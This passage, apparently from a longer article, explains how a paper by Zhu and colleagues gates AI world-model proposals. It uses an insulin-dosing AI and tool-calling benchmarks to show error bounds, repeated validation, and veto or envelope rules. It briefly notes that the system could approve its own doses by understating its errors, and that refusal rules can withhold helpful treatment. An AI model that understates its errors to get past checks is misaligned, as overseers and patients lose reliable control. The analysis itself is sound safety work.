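5. With a correct world model, the same planner would have chosen B and scored p on average. The world model therefore accounts for p of the loss, and the planner, which never considers C, accounts for the remaining 1 − p.

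The whole loss is due to the world model if p is 1 and to the planner if p is 0. The records are identical in both cases because the agent only tries A. The world model's accuracy record doesn't distinguish the cases either, because the model correctly predicts every failure of A. No method that uses only these records can tell the two cases apart better than chance in the worst case. The same holds if the planner estimates the value of its options from a limited number of random rollouts.

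An insulin AI could get stuck this way if it always gave 4 units to a certain kind of patient whose glucose then stayed too high. The world model may underestimate the benefit of 8 units, or the planner may never consider splitting the dose. Records of 4-unit doses fit both explanations. If developers retrain the planner against a misleading world model, they may reinforce the bad decision.

Despite the theorem, monitoring can still catch some bad forecasts. If the model predicts a lowest reading of 130 mg/dL and the patient's reading falls to 40, the forecast was plainly wrong. But monitoring can't reveal what would have followed from actions the system never took. Zhu and colleagues tested this on 400 pairs of small artificial worlds that differed in the effect of one untried action. Their method identified the cause 50.25% of the time from the existing records, and every time after enough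 trials of the missing action.

### Accepting one action at a time

Zhu and colleagues therefore propose to judge each decision separately. Their gate compares the proposed action with a reference, such as the dose in the hospital's protocol, and calculates

T = S − B − ξ

S is the predicted gain over the reference, B is a bound on how far the world model's error could distort that gain, and ξ is a bound on the error from running a limited number of rollouts. The system takes the proposed action only if T is positive, which means S exceeds B + ξ. If S exceeds ξ but not B + ξ, the action looks promising but needs more evidence about the model. If S doesn't exceed ξ, the system keeps the reference for now. Running more rollouts reduces ξ but doesn't change B.

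Accuracy alone can't replace this comparison, because a tiny model error can reverse the order of two actions that are almost equally good. A model can also be completely wrong about something irrelevant, such as the colour of the hospital room, and still rank every dose correctly.

The simplest version of the error bound assumes that the model's probability for any possible next state or set of states is wrong by at most ε. If the score per step lies between 0 and R, and the model knows the scoring rule exactly, the allowance for one action over H steps is

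b = ½ H(H − 1) R ε

The allowance grows roughly with the square of the horizon because a mistake at one step can affect the score at every later step. With four steps, an error in the first transition can affect three later scores, one in the second can affect two, and one in the third can affect one. That makes six in all, so with R = 1 and ε = 0.01 the allowance is 0.06. The comparison involves two actions, each with its own allowance, so the predicted gain has to clear twice that amount:

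| Steps | Allowance for one action | Gain needed over the reference | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 4 |
| 12 | 0.66 | 1.32 | 12 |
| 50 | 12.25 | 24.5 | 50 |
| 101 | 50.5 | 101 | 101 |

At 50 steps, the proposed action has to gain almost half of the available points. From 101 steps on, no action can pass, even though the model is 99% accurate in this sense at every step. Zhu and colleagues give an example in which the real error comes close to the bound when ε is small, so no formula could remove this growth in every case. Developers can get tighter bounds for particular actions if they know more about how the errors affect the score.

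Developers can also use conformal prediction to estimate B from real cases. The probability that a proposed action is no improvement and the gate still accepts it is then at most a chosen level, such as 5%. That percentage is of all proposals, not just accepted ones, so if the gate accepts 100 of 1,000 proposals, up to 50 of those 100 could be mistakes without breaking the guarantee.

### When the model keeps learning

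One result in *Dual-Frontier* applies directly to models that change. Developers first try every action in every situation in the real world and record how often each outcome follows. They can then check any later version of the model against these measurements, which remain valid after retraining because they describe the world rather than the model. In one small simulated example, 664 real trials covered 200 later decisions, while testing each decision from scratch to the same standard would have taken 350,400 trials.

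This works only if the world stays the same and has few enough situations to test. To measure every probability to within a, with a chance α of any failure, the paper's formula requires

n = (D ln 2 + ln(4m/α)) / (2a²)

trials of each combination, where D is the number of situations and m the number of combinations of situation and action. One of the paper's own artificial worlds has 16 situations and 4 actions, so m = 64. With a = 0.01 and α = 0.05, n is about 98,000, or 6.3 million trials altogether. A hospital has far more than 16 kinds of patient, and it can't try dangerous doses on any of them.

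If the world changes, developers have to test again, and repeated testing also makes it more likely that an inadequate version will pass by luck. Suppose each new version of the insulin model has to catch 59 lows out of 59 to support a claim that it catches at least 95% of lows. A version that catches slightly less than 95% has nearly a 5% chance of passing. If developers test twenty such versions on different patients, the chance that at least one passes is about 60%.

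Zhu and colleagues deal with this by making each test stricter than the last. They allow test number k an error probability of

ε / (k(k + 1))

These add up to no more than ε, however many tests there are. With ε = 0.05, the first version would have to catch 72 lows out of 72, and the tenth 151 out of 151. If 2% of patients have a low, the tenth test needs about 7,550 patients, and a change control plan with monthly updates would have to provide for that many.

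### Tests on software tools

In their artificial worlds, Zhu and colleagues compared the gate with a rule that accepts any action with a positive predicted gain. Over 11,520 proposals, the simple rule led to harmful decisions in 5.10% of cases and the gate in 0.30%. They then tried the gate on AI agents that call software functions, for example to look up a booking. The agent chose a function and its inputs. A separate world model, Qwen-AgentWorld, then proposed a revision and predicted its consequences, and a rule decided whether to accept the revision. Every rule judged the same revisions. The researchers used 20% of the requests to calibrate the error bound and the rest for testing.

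The table gives the share of tasks that an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, completed correctly on three benchmarks:

| Rule for accepting revisions | BFCL v4 | API-Bank | NexusRaven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (no world model) | 69% | 65% | 56% |
| Always | 23% | 67% | 63% |
| When the world model is confident | 35% | 89% | 82% |
| When repeated predictions agree | 46% | 97% | 97% |
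| When the predicted risk is low | 42% | 94% | 91% |
| Dual-Frontier gate | 78% | 99% | 98% |

On BFCL v4, always trusting the world model cut success from 69% to 23%, and confidence poorly predicted its mistakes. The gate did better than ignoring the world model, but every simpler rule did worse than ignoring it. On the other two benchmarks, checking whether repeated predictions agreed worked almost as well as the gate. Results were similar for a second agent, based on Qwen3-8B, though on BFCL v4 the gate raised its success only from 76% to 79%.

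The researchers also tested the gate with parts removed. The Llama agent's success rate on BFCL v4 was 70% without the allowance for model error, barely better than with no world model, and 76% without the allowance for the limited number of predictions. Most of the gate's benefit on this benchmark therefore came from the allowance for model error, which more rollouts can't reduce.

### From wrong function calls to physical harm

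These results show that a gate can make a poor world model useful, but they are weak evidence about physical harm. A wrong function call on a benchmark only lowers a score. Even with the gate, 22% of the BFCL v4 tasks went unsolved, and no hospital would accept that failure rate for giving insulin. Zhu and colleagues also state that the mathematical certificate they derive for small artificial worlds does not cover the benchmark tests.

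Calibration is much harder with patients. A benchmark has a correct answer for each request, so the researchers could score both the original call and the revision. A patient who receives 10 units can't also receive 18 under the same conditions, so nobody observes the gain from choosing one over the other. A hospital could estimate the average gain with a randomised trial. *Dual-Frontier* includes a formula for such direct tests, in which the true average gain exceeds

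measured average gain − H R √(2 ln(1/α) / n)

with probability at least 1 − α after n pairs of trials. If the score is the number of hours in the target range over six hours, a measured gain of 1.5 hours would need 96 pairs of patients to show any improvement with 95% confidence. A gain of 45 minutes would need 384.

A dose with a proven average gain can still seriously harm some patients. Suppose it gives 98 of 100 patients two more hours in the target range and causes seizures in the other two. Designers could subtract 100 points for each hour with a dangerous low, but this would widen the range of possible scores from 1 to 101 points per step and increase the error allowance in proportion. With six hourly steps and ε = 0.01, the gain needed would rise from 0.3 points to 30.3, while extra hours in range can add at most 6. The gate would then accept only doses that avoided a serious harm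 the reference dose was likely to cause. This caution is reasonable, but it would make the gate useless for most routine improvements.

The paper is also clear that its bounds don't extend to an action missing from the validation data, such as the 18-unit dose.

### Four rules for the insulin AI

A hospital could give rehearsal more or less authority over treatment. Four possible rules would treat the 18-unit proposal as follows:

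| Rule | Result for the 18-unit proposal | What the hospital needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Veto only: rollouts can block a dose but never authorise one | Refused, because the protocol stops at 10 units | A protocol or a doctor to authorise doses |
| Envelope: clean rollouts can authorise a dose within approved limits | Refused, because it is outside the limits | Validation across the whole envelope |
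| Error bound: rollouts can authorise a dose if its predicted gain exceeds the possible error | Refused, because nobody has measured the error at 18 units | A valid error bound for each proposed dose |
| Small trial: rollouts can only justify a limited test on the patient | Staff give a smaller dose and measure the response | A test that is safe and informative |

A veto is the easiest rule to justify because the world model can only block actions, so missing a danger doesn't authorise anything. Staff could still become careless if they took the absence of a veto as approval. A veto can also block safe actions. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 permitted doses would cause a dangerous low, and that the model blocks 75% of these and 5% of the safe doses. It would block 15 dangerous doses and 49 safe ones, so about three patients would wait for safe treatment for each low it prevented. That may be worthwhile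 if a doctor can review a blocked dose within minutes, but may not be if the patient has to wait until morning.

An envelope lets the AI act without a doctor, which could matter on a busy night. It works like the envelope for virtual toolchains in the EU's vehicle rules. The hospital has to run a large validation study that includes doses the planner chose, and test again whenever the model or the patients change. The limit is also crude, because it allows 10 units but not 11, although the risk hardly changes between them, and it allows a poor forecast at 9 units if the case is otherwise ordinary.

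A separate error bound for each dose can be more discriminating. Suppose the protocol gives another patient 8 units and the AI proposes 6, and that studies have shown ε to be at most 0.01 for both. Over six hourly steps, the predicted gain must exceed 0.3 hours in the target range, plus the allowance for limited rollouts. A gain of half an hour could pass, but ten minutes would not. For 18 units, the developers might guess that ε is 0.2. The allowance for that dose would then be 3 hours, and even a predicted gain of two hours would fail. But a guess provides no guarantee, and one that was too low would let the dose through. An outside assessor therefore needs to set the bounds, or the system could authorise its own proposals by underestimating its errors.

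A small trial produces the evidence that rehearsal lacks. For the patient at 400 mg/dL, staff could give 6 units, which the protocol already permits, and wait until most of the insulin has acted. If each unit lowers glucose by 15 mg/dL, the reading should be about 310, and if each lowers it by 20, about 280. Staff can tell these apart with a glucose meter. In the first case, another 12 units would lower glucose to 130, but in the second they would lower it to 40, so the doctor would choose a smaller dose. A trial of 2 units would be safer but less informative, since the two predictions would differ by only 10 mg/dL and a meter error of 6 in each reading could hide most of that difference.

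The trial keeps the patient at high glucose for several hours, and a meal or an infection during the wait could distort the result. A small dose may also fail to reveal an effect that appears only at large ones. A robot can push a door gently before pushing hard, but some actions, such as cutting a cable, have no small version. An insulin drip into a vein is closer to a reversible trial than an injection is, because staff can stop it and its effect fades much sooner.

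The hospital might combine these rules by letting the AI choose doses up to 10 units within a validated envelope, using the error bound to decide when to depart from the protocol dose, and holding a review whenever a simulation shows a low. It would require a small trial before allowing larger doses.

### Refusals and emergencies

All four rules sometimes refuse a dose that would have helped. A patient whose glucose stays very high can become dehydrated, and a severe lack of insulin can lead to ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that can kill. These harms are easy to overlook because a refusal doesn't look like an accident. The EU's definition of a critical occurrence requires a collision, and a similar rule for hospitals might record every case of low glucose after an injection but none of the harm from withheld doses. The hospital should follow up refused proposals as well as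 accepted ones.

In an emergency there may be no time for a trial or a second opinion. Suppose an 18-unit dose would prevent the harm of waiting, and a dangerous low would be about as bad as that harm. Giving the dose is then better than waiting if it is less risky. If the chance of serious model error puts the risk of the dose at 5%, staff should wait when the risk of waiting is 1% and act when it is 30%. The decision changes because the patient's condition is different, even though the rollouts are the same. More clean rollouts can't lower the 5% by much.

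Doing nothing is also rarely the only alternative. Hospitals already treat ketoacidosis with fluids, an insulin drip and frequent measurements. If that treatment reduces the patient's risk to 2%, it is better than an untested injection with a risk of 5%, even though the injection is better than waiting.

Vehicle engineers prepare for such moments by approving a fallback in advance. The EU regulation defines a "minimal risk manoeuvre" as one that reduces risk by stopping the vehicle in a safe condition, so a car that can't handle a situation doesn't have to generate a new action. Stopping isn't always safe, such as on a railway crossing, and manufacturers must report failures to reach a safe stop when one was necessary. A hospital could similarly specify an emergency treatment and the readings that permit it. A glucose meter and a blood ketone test, not the insulin AI, should determine when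 those conditions are met. Otherwise, the AI's forecast of disaster could justify skipping the checks on its forecast for the dose.
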